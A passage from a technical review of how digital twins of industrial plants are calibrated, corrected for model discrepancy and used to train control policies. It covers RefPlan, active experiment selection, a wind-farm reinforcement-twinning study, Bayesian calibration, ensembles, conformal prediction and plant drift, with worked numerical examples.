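Ni and colleagues prove that such cases exist by constructing a pair of two-option problems. The theorem does not establish how often they arise, and the opposite case is also easy to construct. In the operating-mode example, the worst-case policy earns half a unit more whenever the new mode turns out to be bad. The theorem is therefore a reason to reject the claim that pessimism is always best, but it does not imply that the Bayesian policy will do better on any particular plant.

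### Planning with an updated belief

*Reflect-then-Plan* adds adaptation to a policy that engineers have already trained by a pessimistic method. Its algorithm, RefPlan, keeps an explicit approximate belief and plans afresh at every step:

1. A recurrent network reads everything observed so far in the run and outputs a normal distribution over a hidden variable, which stands for the unknown features of the real system.
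2. The program draws several values of this variable. Each value gives a different model of what happens next.
3. In each model, it simulates many short action sequences proposed by the pessimistic policy and adds an estimate of the return after the last step.
4. It averages the proposed actions, with a weight for each sequence proportional to exp(κ × predicted return), and then averages the results over the models.
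5. It carries out the first action, observes the result and starts again.

The constant κ controls how strongly the plan favours high predicted returns. If κ is 1, two sequences with predicted returns of 10 and 12 get weights of 12% and 88%. This weighting also favours sequences that a model overrates. Drawing the sequences from a pessimistic policy limits this problem, because such a policy rarely proposes actions far from the records.

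Jeong and colleagues report that RefPlan consistently improved policies from several pessimistic methods on standard simulated benchmarks. It was also more robust than competing methods when the robot started in unfamiliar states, data were scarce, or the system's behaviour had changed since the data were collected. The last test is especially relevant to digital twins of plants that change with age.

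RefPlan learns from new information but doesn't choose actions to obtain it. Its planning step scores each sequence by predicted reward, without counting what an action would reveal about the plant, so it won't try the new operating mode just to learn about it. Averaging actions can also produce a poor compromise. If the planned adjustment is large and positive under one plausible model but large and negative under another, the average is close to zero, which may be wrong under both.

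### Mistakes the plant has to survive

Adaptation depends on the policy being able to make a mistake, notice it and recover. Ni and colleagues accept this condition and recommend NEUBAY where the policy is allowed to adapt during operation. They suggest restoring an uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

A Bayes-adaptive policy weighs possible damage against possible gain. Suppose one step in the bad version of the new mode also causes damage worth D units. The trial still gains 40 units if the mode is good, but now loses 0.5 + D if it is bad. With equal probabilities, the policy makes the trial only if D is below 39.5. It avoids trials that are too dangerous without any added pessimism, if the reward includes the damage and the belief is right.

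The argument for caution is strong when the posterior may be wrong. Suppose D is 100 and the posterior gives the bad version a probability of 10%, when half of such plants actually have it. Under the posterior, the trial has an expected gain of 26 units, but it really loses 30 on average. A worst-case planner avoids this mistake as long as its set of possible versions includes the bad one, because it ignores the probabilities.

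Some failures also give no warning. In the earlier example, where the breakdown risk is either 0 or 2% per step, the new mode looks the same in both cases until a breakdown occurs. Each step without one makes the safe version more probable, so the policy never has a reason to switch back. A breakdown reveals the risk, but it is permanent, so the information comes too late to use. The best adaptive policy has the same average return, 67, as simply switching to the new mode, and it still loses 26 units on average in half of the plants.

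If a bearing began to vibrate several hours before it failed, memory would become useful again, because the policy could try the new mode and switch back at the first vibration. The choice between adaptation and caution therefore depends on the plant as much as on the algorithm. Adaptation makes sense when evidence of a mistake arrives before serious harm and enough running time remains for the gains from learning to outweigh the losses from testing.

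The benchmarks are weak evidence on this question because a simulated robot that falls over loses only the rewards it would have earned in the rest of that run, and it can start again undamaged. An operator could combine the two approaches by letting an adaptive policy experiment only within limits that a safety filter enforces. But if the better mode lies outside those limits, the policy will never find it.

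### Choosing what to measure

An adaptive policy cannot correct an error that all its training models share. Engineers have to refit the twin to fix such an error, and they may need to run the plant in a new way to get useful data. They can experiment wherever the plausible models disagree, as Ruah and colleagues did on their simulated wireless network, or only where the disagreement could change the policy.

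The two operating modes show the difference. Without an experiment, the best choice between them has an average return of 60. If engineers knew what the new mode earns, they could always choose the better mode and average 80, so the knowledge is worth 20 units. Now suppose the current mode earns 1 per step instead of 0.6. The models disagree about the new mode as much as before, but the experiment is worth nothing because the current mode is at least as good whichever model is right.

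Calculating this value exactly requires finding the best policy for every possible result of every possible experiment, which is rarely practical. In *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use an approximation. They study drug manufacturing with living cells, where experiments are so expensive that engineers often have no more than 10 to 20 samples. Their twin uses equations with unknown constants to describe how cells grow, take up nutrients and produce waste.

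Their method, the Actor-Simulator, uses an uncertainty score for each state and action. The score measures how much doubt about the constants affects the predicted discounted return, not just the next state. A constant that has little influence on the return contributes little to the score, however uncertain it is. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Fit the twin's constants to all the data collected so far.
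2. Run the next experiment at the state and action with the highest score, and add the result to the data.
3. Train a policy in the twin, with a penalty on actions that have a high score.

The same score therefore guides experiments toward the regions it steers the policy away from. This separates learning from production, so the policy that runs the process does not have to take risks to learn.

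Zheng and colleagues prove that if the estimates of the constants converge to their true values as data accumulate, the policy converges to the best one for the real process. In numerical experiments with up to 40 unknown constants, their method was significantly better than a leading Gaussian-process method and a random baseline at both estimating the constants and finding a good policy.

The "physical" process in these experiments was a simulation. The theory also assumes that the twin's equations can reproduce the process exactly with some setting of the constants. And the method chooses a state as well as an action for each experiment. A laboratory can prepare a cell culture with a chosen nutrient level, but the operator of a power grid can't put the grid into a chosen state just for an experiment.

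People can sometimes supply corrections without an experiment. RENEW, by Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, uses human preferences to repair the parts of a model that a policy exploits. This could work well for errors that people recognise on sight, such as a simulated robot passing through a wall. It is less promising for errors in probabilities. A person who watches a plant run smoothly for 50 simulated steps can't tell whether its true breakdown risk is 0 or 2% per step.

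### A wrong twin as a starting point

Refitting can't fully repair a twin whose equations are wrong. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) uses a twin with intentionally incorrect equations. This is a harder test than the original reinforcement twinning by Schena and colleagues, where the twin had the right equations from the start.

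The system is a simplified wind farm, with three devices in a row that extract energy from a moving fluid. The first device slows the flow that reaches the other two, but the flow recovers faster if that device's setting oscillates at the right strength and frequency. The return is the average total power minus a penalty for uneven output between the devices. The policy has 13 adjustable parameters.

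The "physical" system is again a simulation. In it, heavy recent use of an upstream device makes the devices downstream of it less effective. The twin's equations omit this effect, and no setting of the twin's six unknown parameters can reproduce it.

#### Data that the old controller could not provide

The old controller ran all three devices at nearly full strength. Fifty trial runs under it gave practically no information about four of the six parameters, and more such runs would not have helped, because those four affect the flow only when the first device oscillates.

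Mendez and colleagues therefore collected 52 runs with oscillating commands. At each update, the program used the twin to predict how strongly each parameter would affect the sensor readings under 16 candidate command patterns. It then chose the pattern expected to give the most information about the least certain combination of parameters. Unlike the Actor-Simulator's criterion, this one does not account for whether the return depends on that combination, so some of the runs may have improved parts of the twin that the policy did not need.

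#### Leaving the twin's own optimum

The program next found the policy with the highest predicted return in the refitted twin, and then searched for a better one by testing policies on the simulated physical system. It predicts a policy's real return as

real return = b₀ + b₁ × twin's prediction + δ(π) + noise

The program estimates b₀ and b₁ from the measured returns. The correction δ is a Gaussian process over the policy's settings, which captures errors that vary between policies. Suppose the twin predicted returns of 100 and 120 for two policies, and the measured returns were 85 and 90. The line through these points has b₀ = 60 and b₁ = 0.25. If the twin predicts 140 for a third policy, the estimate for it is about 95 before applying δ. If the twin's predictions are unrelated to the measured returns, b₁ will be close to 0 and the predictions will have little effect on the program's estimates,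 while a negative b₁ would reverse the twin's ranking of the policies.

To choose each trial, the program draws 128 candidates from a box around the twin's best policy. It tests the one with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate might beat the best policy so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best policy so far lies close to a side of the box, the program doubles the box's width in that direction, so measured results can move the search away from the twin's optimum.

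The program also guards against the optimiser's curse in the trials themselves. A single run may score well because the flow happened to be favourable, so the program ranks the tested policies by their posterior mean returns instead of their highest measured returns.

#### What the twin contributed

These are the returns on the simulated physical system. The search results are averages over 50 repetitions, after 500 trial runs each:

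| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Old controller | 39.1 |
| Twin's best policy, before any search | 93.7 |
| Search in a fixed box around the twin's best policy, twin refitted during the search | 96.4 |
| Search over all policies, without the twin | 97.9 |
| The same, with 2,048 candidates per trial | 99.6 |

The twin's predicted returns were substantially biased, yet its best policy more than doubled the old controller's return. A search guided by the twin outperformed the unguided searches from its first trials. But when the guided search was confined to a fixed box, the unguided searches eventually overtook it because the best policies lay outside the box.

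The guided search still performed best when the box could expand. In the version that did not refit the twin, the final policies averaged 117.6 units of total power, with a standard deviation of 7.6 between the devices. Subtracting the penalty, which is roughly twice this standard deviation, gives a return of about 102. The policies from the fixed box produced more power, about 134 units, but distributed it far less evenly between the devices.

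Within the fixed box, how the search used the twin's predictions made little difference. The average return was 95.8 whether the formula used the twin's predictions or a constant, and refitting the twin during the search raised the average to 96.4. At least by the end of the search, the twin had helped mainly by showing where to start looking.

The twin omitted the interaction between the devices, but it had the right form of equation for the effect of oscillation, which was the main opportunity for improvement. A twin without that equation would probably have directed the search toward much less useful policies. The search needed 500 trials to gain about 8 units over the twin's best policy. Apart from limits on each device's command, nothing prevented a trial policy from performing badly. That matters little in a simulated flow but could be expensive on a real wind farm.

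## When the uncertainty estimate is itself wrong

The wind-farm twin left out an interaction between the devices that no setting of its parameters could reproduce. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) points out that every simulator has some error of this kind. Averaging, pessimism and adaptation all use a posterior or an ensemble to indicate where the twin may be wrong. If the real system is not among the plausible models, the stated uncertainty can shrink towards zero while the error stays the same.

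### More data and the same error

Suppose a twin allows only two restart probabilities for a pump, 20% and 50%, initially considered equally probable. The true probability is 40%. If 40 of 100 trials succeed, the posterior favours 50% over 20% by about 4,700 to 1. The operator is then almost certain of a wrong value, and more trials will increase that certainty. Bayesian fitting compares the available settings only with each other, so the posterior narrows around the one that fits best, even if it fits poorly.

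The standard example is a "simple machine" that turns effort into work, which Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied in *Learning about Physical Parameters*. The simulator assumes that work equals βx, where x is the effort and β is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share of the effort:

real work = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the estimates of β that result from ignoring the friction, with their posterior standard deviations in brackets.

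| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate is 3 standard deviations too low with 11 measurements and 6.6 too low with 91. Only the estimate of 0.656 is close to the true value, and that is by chance, since adding data from the same range lowers it to 0.605.

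The estimate also depends on which part of the curve the data come from, because a different straight line fits each part best. So if the estimate of a supposedly fixed constant changes with the plant's load, the equations are probably wrong.

O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling. The object warms to a peak of 12.17 degrees at time 2.24, and then cools. The simulator predicts a peak of 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55 when it is fitted to 91 readings from the early warming, up to time 1. Readings up to time 4, which include the peak, bring the prediction to 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. This is much closer to the true peak, but a controller using it would calculate a 97% probability that the object stays below a limit of 12 degrees, which the object in fact exceeds.

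### A term for the twin's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a remedy that adds the simulator's error to the equation:

observation = simulator output(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy, δ(x), is the error that remains at the true parameter values. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a Gaussian process and infer it together with θ. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes building a digital twin with the same equation. Engineers estimate δ from measurements and add it to the simulator's output as a correction.

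For the simple machine, the correction works well inside the recorded range. With data on efforts up to 4, O'Hagan's prediction of the work at an effort of 1.5 improves with more measurements. The correction also makes the posterior for β much wider, and more data no longer narrow it, but it still misses 0.65.

β stays uncertain because the data reveal only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine really does 1.18 units of work. Any value of β can match this with a suitable δ:

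| β | Simulator output | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.18 |
| 0.565 | 1.13 | +0.05 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | −0.12 |

The same holds at every other effort, so β is unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data cannot determine it. Only the prior can make one row more probable than another. A Gaussian process prior centred on zero makes small discrepancies more probable, and therefore also values of β near the best straight-line fit, which is the wrong answer the method was meant to correct.

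Engineers often know something about the missing physics. In the simple machine, friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. O'Hagan built this into the prior by requiring the discrepancy δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0 and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind.

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, make the parameters identifiable by fixing the average discrepancy in advance, with zero as the default. In their test, the real output is 3x + sin(2πx) and the simulator's output is θx. From 31 measurements with little noise, their estimates of θ average 2.997, while an ordinary least-squares fit would give about 2.52. But the default assumption holds in this test, because the missing sine wave averages exactly zero over the range they used. In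 the simple machine, friction always reduces the work, so the average discrepancy isn't zero, and the same default would give a β of about 0.57 for efforts from 0 to 4. Li and Xiong acknowledge that the data can't supply the average, and for a falling ball they use knowledge of air resistance to choose a nonzero value.

Two papers report more encouraging results on small examples. In *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), minimising the squared error gave an estimate of 0.25 for a parameter whose true value was 0, because the parameter absorbed the simulator's structural error. With an explicit term for that error, most of the posterior lay near 0, although the paper notes that its set-up may be optimistic. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) estimates the strength of gravity from experiments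 that a simple model does not fit well. Adding such a term widened the posterior until it included the true value. The estimate became less precise but reflected the uncertainty better, which is often the most the method can achieve without good prior knowledge.

### When a controller leaves the recorded range

A controller that stays within the recorded range may not need the true β. Suppose each unit of work earns 1 and each unit of effort costs 0.5. The most profitable effort is 2.8, which earns 0.20. The straight-line twin predicts a profit on every unit of effort, so an optimiser restricted to the recorded range chooses the maximum, 4, and earns 0.17. A good estimate of δ would correct even this small mistake.

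The loss is much larger if the optimiser can choose any effort up to 20. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the twin predicts a profit of 1.42 at an effort of 20, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The real result is a loss of 3.5, about 20 standard deviations below the prediction. Pessimism based on this posterior would not prevent the mistake, because even the posterior's 5th percentile is a profit of about 1.

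Adding a discrepancy term δ may not prevent this exploitation either. Far from the data, the Gaussian process for δ returns to its prior mean of zero and its prior uncertainty, so the mean prediction again comes from the fitted simulator alone. Suppose engineers give δ a prior standard deviation of 0.1, roughly the straight line's largest error within the recorded range, and the standard deviation of β widens to 0.03. The prediction's total standard deviation at an effort of 20 is then about 0.6, and a cautious optimiser still predicts a profit.

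O'Hagan draws the same conclusion about extrapolation in general, where prediction intervals become wide and "may still not be wide enough". Extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the recorded range, and he calls this knowledge seriously challenging to obtain. For example, his conditions on the slope at 0.5 and 1.5 do not determine the friction at 20. An operator without such knowledge has a strong reason to limit the policy to recorded conditions, whatever the posterior implies about other conditions.

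### Correcting a known error in bioprocess twins

Some errors are easier to correct because engineers know their source. *Bias-Aware Adjoint Calibration and Optimal Control of Stochastic Multiscale Bioprocess Digital Twins* (Choy and Xie, 2026) studies twins of cell cultures whose equations are assumed to be right, and the error comes from fitting them. The equations describe continuous random change, but measurements arrive every four hours. For most such equations, nobody can calculate the exact mean and variance of the state four hours later, so the method approximates them with a series and drops the later terms.

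An approximation in the simulator can bias a parameter estimate. If cells grow at a rate of 0.05 per hour, their number increases by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.221, in four hours. A first-order approximation, 1 + 4 × rate, gives this factor only if the rate is 0.055. With more data, the estimate will still settle on 0.055, because the error is in the formula. But engineers can calculate the first term the approximation omits, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.049. Choy and Xie apply the same idea to many parameters at once, using a second-order series in their experiments.

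They then put both the estimated bias and the remaining uncertainty into the control objective. With a single parameter, it becomes

corrected return = J + J′b + ½J″(b² + σ²)

J is the policy's return at the fitted parameter value, and J′ and J″ are its slope and curvature as the parameter changes. The bias b is the estimated difference between the true and fitted values, and σ is the standard deviation due to limited data. More runs reduce σ, but b stays the same unless the engineers measure more often or keep more terms.

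Suppose b is −0.2 and the curvatures are zero. Policy A has a predicted return of 100 and a slope of 30, so its corrected return is 94. Policy B has a predicted return of 98 and a slope of 5, so its corrected return is 97. The correction reverses the ranking because policy A's predicted return depends more on the overestimated parameter. The σ term is an average over parameter values rather than a penalty, so uncertainty raises a policy's score when the curvature is positive, as it did for the plant with an unknown breakdown risk.

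Choy and Xie also prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

(Δt)^(l + 1) + 1/√(nT)

Here Δt is the time between measurements, l is the order of the series, n is the number of runs and T is the number of measurements in each run. With a second-order series, measuring twice as often cuts the first term to an eighth. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the second term. The result describes how the loss shrinks as measurements become more frequent but omits the constants, so an operator can't use it to calculate the loss at a fixed interval of four hours.

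The experiments simulate cultures of stem cells over 48 hours. Every four hours, the policy decides how much of the nutrient medium to replace, and the reward balances cell growth against the cost of medium and the build-up of lactate, a waste product. In the hardest version of the test on flat cell layers, 40 parameters are unknown. These are the approximate averages after 80 runs:

| | Choy and Xie | Gaussian process | Random experiments |
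|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Return | 230 | 180 | 135 |

Choy and Xie's method also performed best with 20 and 30 unknown parameters, and in a more complex model where the cells grow in clumps. Each comparison averages five repetitions. Unlike the baselines, the method both corrects for bias and chooses experiments by their likely effect on the return, so the gains do not show how much the correction alone contributed.

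The "physical" culture was another simulator with known true parameters, although earlier work had checked that simulator against laboratory data. This evidence supports correcting approximation errors that engineers can calculate, but it does not address a missing reaction or a wrong equation, where there is no dropped term to add back.

### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

An ensemble detects error only where its members disagree. Suppose engineers fitted the earlier straight-line twin many times to resampled records, and the slopes varied around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At an action of 1.5, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, while their shared error would be 3.15, about 200 times larger.

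Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat disagreement as a good indicator of model error "assuming sufficient model capacity", that is, if the networks are flexible enough to represent the system. In an illustration, they map an ensemble's uncertainty and its true one-step error, and both are low near the training data and high elsewhere. This is useful evidence that disagreement tracks error in flexible networks, but it does not measure how often confident predictions are wrong, which is what matters once an optimiser starts searching for such cases.

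Flexible ensemble members can still make the same mistake, because they usually share the same records, design and training method. If a pump's output falls sharply just beyond the recorded speeds, every network may extend the smooth trend it learned at lower speeds. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between members. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, five members will typically differ from their average by 0.32, while that average will typically be wrong by 0.96. Adding more members barely reduces that error. Combining the networks with a physics-based model would probably help more, because the two kinds of model are less likely to make the same errors.

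Variational posteriors can fail in a less obvious way. In the earlier example of two network weights with a correlation of 0.99, suppose each has a true standard deviation of 1. Predictions under recorded conditions depend on the difference between the weights, which the data determine well. Predictions under new conditions depend on their sum, which remains very uncertain. Treating the weights as independent makes both predictions look equally certain:

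| Prediction depends on | True standard deviation | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (recorded conditions) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Sum (new conditions) | 2.0 | 0.20 |

In a test on the plant's records, this posterior's uncertainty would look slightly too large, but under new conditions it would be ten times too small.

### Optimising against a faulty penalty

An uncertainty penalty gives the optimiser a new quantity to exploit. The optimiser favours policies with high predicted return and low estimated uncertainty, and both estimates may be wrong.

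Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 0, and the twin's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 for every policy. The uncertainty estimate is correct for 90 of them but is only 0.3 for the other 10. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return would select one of those 10 one time in ten. Subtracting twice the estimated uncertainty from each prediction before choosing would select one of them about nine times in ten, and the chosen policy's penalised return would average about 4. That average would be 1.5 if the estimates were correct for every policy.

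The penalty here works as intended for 90 policies but makes the other 10 more attractive by comparison. A wider search makes this worse because it is more likely to find a policy whose uncertainty the twin understates. Sending rollouts to a HALT state has the same weakness when the twin labels an unfamiliar action as known. Safety filters that rely on ensemble disagreement also have this weakness. A hard limit on actions, set from the range of the records or the equipment's specifications, does not depend on the uncertainty estimate, so the optimiser can't exploit errors in that estimate to get past the limit.

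### What the available checks can show

A reliability plot tests whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Engineers group predictions by confidence and count how often the predictions in each group were right, as Ruah and colleagues did for their wireless twin. The test is easy to run on existing records, but its results apply only to similar conditions.

The simple machine shows that good coverage at some levels of effort can be misleading about others. The spread of O'Hagan's estimates implies measurement noise of about 0.25, and the straight line is off by at most 0.1 for efforts between 0.1 and 4. Its 90% intervals would therefore contain about 89% of new measurements in that range, but practically none at an effort of 20.

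Averages can also hide failures within the records. If 5 of 100 records come from start-ups, a twin's 90% intervals could miss all 5 and still reach 90% coverage overall by containing 90 of the other 95. Engineers can reduce this risk by plotting start-ups, faults and high loads separately, although each group then has fewer records.

#### Records from a different policy

A stronger check tests the uncertainty estimate on records from a controller whose data was not used to fit the twin. A random tenth of the old controller's records does not provide this test, because the same controller produced the other nine tenths. Holding out a whole operating mode or season comes closer, because a new policy will also run the twin in conditions missing from the fitting data.

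In the simple machine, engineers could fit β using data from efforts below 2 and test the result on efforts from 2 to 4. The fitted line predicts 0.13 too much work on average in the test range, and about 30 measurements would probably reveal the error. The check needs records from at least two distinct ways of running the plant, and many plants don't have them. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that the model is accurate under a third policy that goes further than both.

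#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a guaranteed interval around any model's predictions, even if the model is wrong. Engineers reserve some records and calculate the size of the twin's error on each. With 99 reserved records, the 90th smallest error is the half-width of a 90% interval. The next measurement has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the interval if its error is exchangeable with the reserved ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

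A new policy breaks this condition because it changes which states and actions the plant visits. For the simple machine, errors from efforts below 4 would give a half-width of about 0.4, but the straight line is wrong by 4.8 at an effort of 20. Optimisation also causes problems within familiar conditions, because it selects policies that the model's errors make look better than they are. Successive measurements from one run also depend on each other, so engineers may have to treat each run as a single record.

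Weighting the reserved errors can restore the guarantee if engineers know how much more often the new policy will visit each condition, but it can't make up for conditions missing from the records. Other versions update the interval during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a success. These can keep the long-run rate of misses near its target, but they react only after the plant has departed from the prediction. This delay is acceptable for energy use but much less acceptable for a pressure limit.

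#### Trying to refute the twin

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) ask in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* what ordinary operating records can establish about a twin's response to new actions. One difficulty is confounding, where something missing from the records influenced both the action and the result. If an operator slowed a pump after hearing an unusual, unrecorded noise, the records would link low speeds with breakdowns that the low speeds did not cause.

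Unless we assume there are no such hidden causes, we cannot use the records to prove that the twin is correct, though we can still use them to show that it is wrong. Suppose operators took a certain action in 60% of comparable cases, with an average result of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results the action would have had in the other 40% are unknown, but each would have been between 0 and 1. If operators had always taken the action, the average would therefore have been between 0.48 and 0.88, so a twin that predicts an average outside this range is wrong.

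Apart from sampling error, a twin that predicts 0.95 must be wrong, but one that predicts 0.6 passes the test even though the true average might be 0.85. The test also weakens over long sequences. If the recorded action independently matches the policy's 60% of the time at each step, only 0.6% of records match for ten steps, and the possible range for the true average covers almost the whole scale.

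Confounding is less of a problem where software ran the plant and recorded every input it used, because no hidden observation could have influenced its actions, but poor coverage remains a problem. A limited trial of the new policy on the plant avoids both problems but brings back the risk the twin was meant to avoid.

### When the real system changes

A twin that passes every check can still become wrong as the plant ages or operators replace parts. If engineers keep combining old and new records as though nothing had changed, the posterior narrows around the average of past conditions.

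Suppose a heat leak increases by 0.01 units per day, and engineers measure it once a day with a noise standard deviation of 1. They estimate its current value by averaging all the measurements so far:

| Days of data | Stated standard deviation | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

After 400 days, the estimate is 40 standard deviations too low on average. Using only recent data reduces the lag but increases the effect of noise. The best compromise here is a window of about 27 days, with a typical error of 0.23. More years of records would not make a simple average more accurate than this, so a twin with a much smaller uncertainty estimate is overconfident. If engineers know that the leak grows steadily, they can fit a trend and use older data safely, but this replaces the assumption that the leak is constant with an assumption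 about how it changes.

Engineers can monitor the twin's prediction errors and refit it when they grow, but this works only for parts that the current policy uses. If a backup valve slowly seizes while the controller keeps it shut, the twin's daily predictions will remain accurate, and the error will appear only when a new policy or an emergency opens the valve. A new policy can also make the equipment drift from the twin. A controller that saves energy by switching pumps on and off more often may wear them out faster than past records suggest, so tests from before the change gradually become less reliable.
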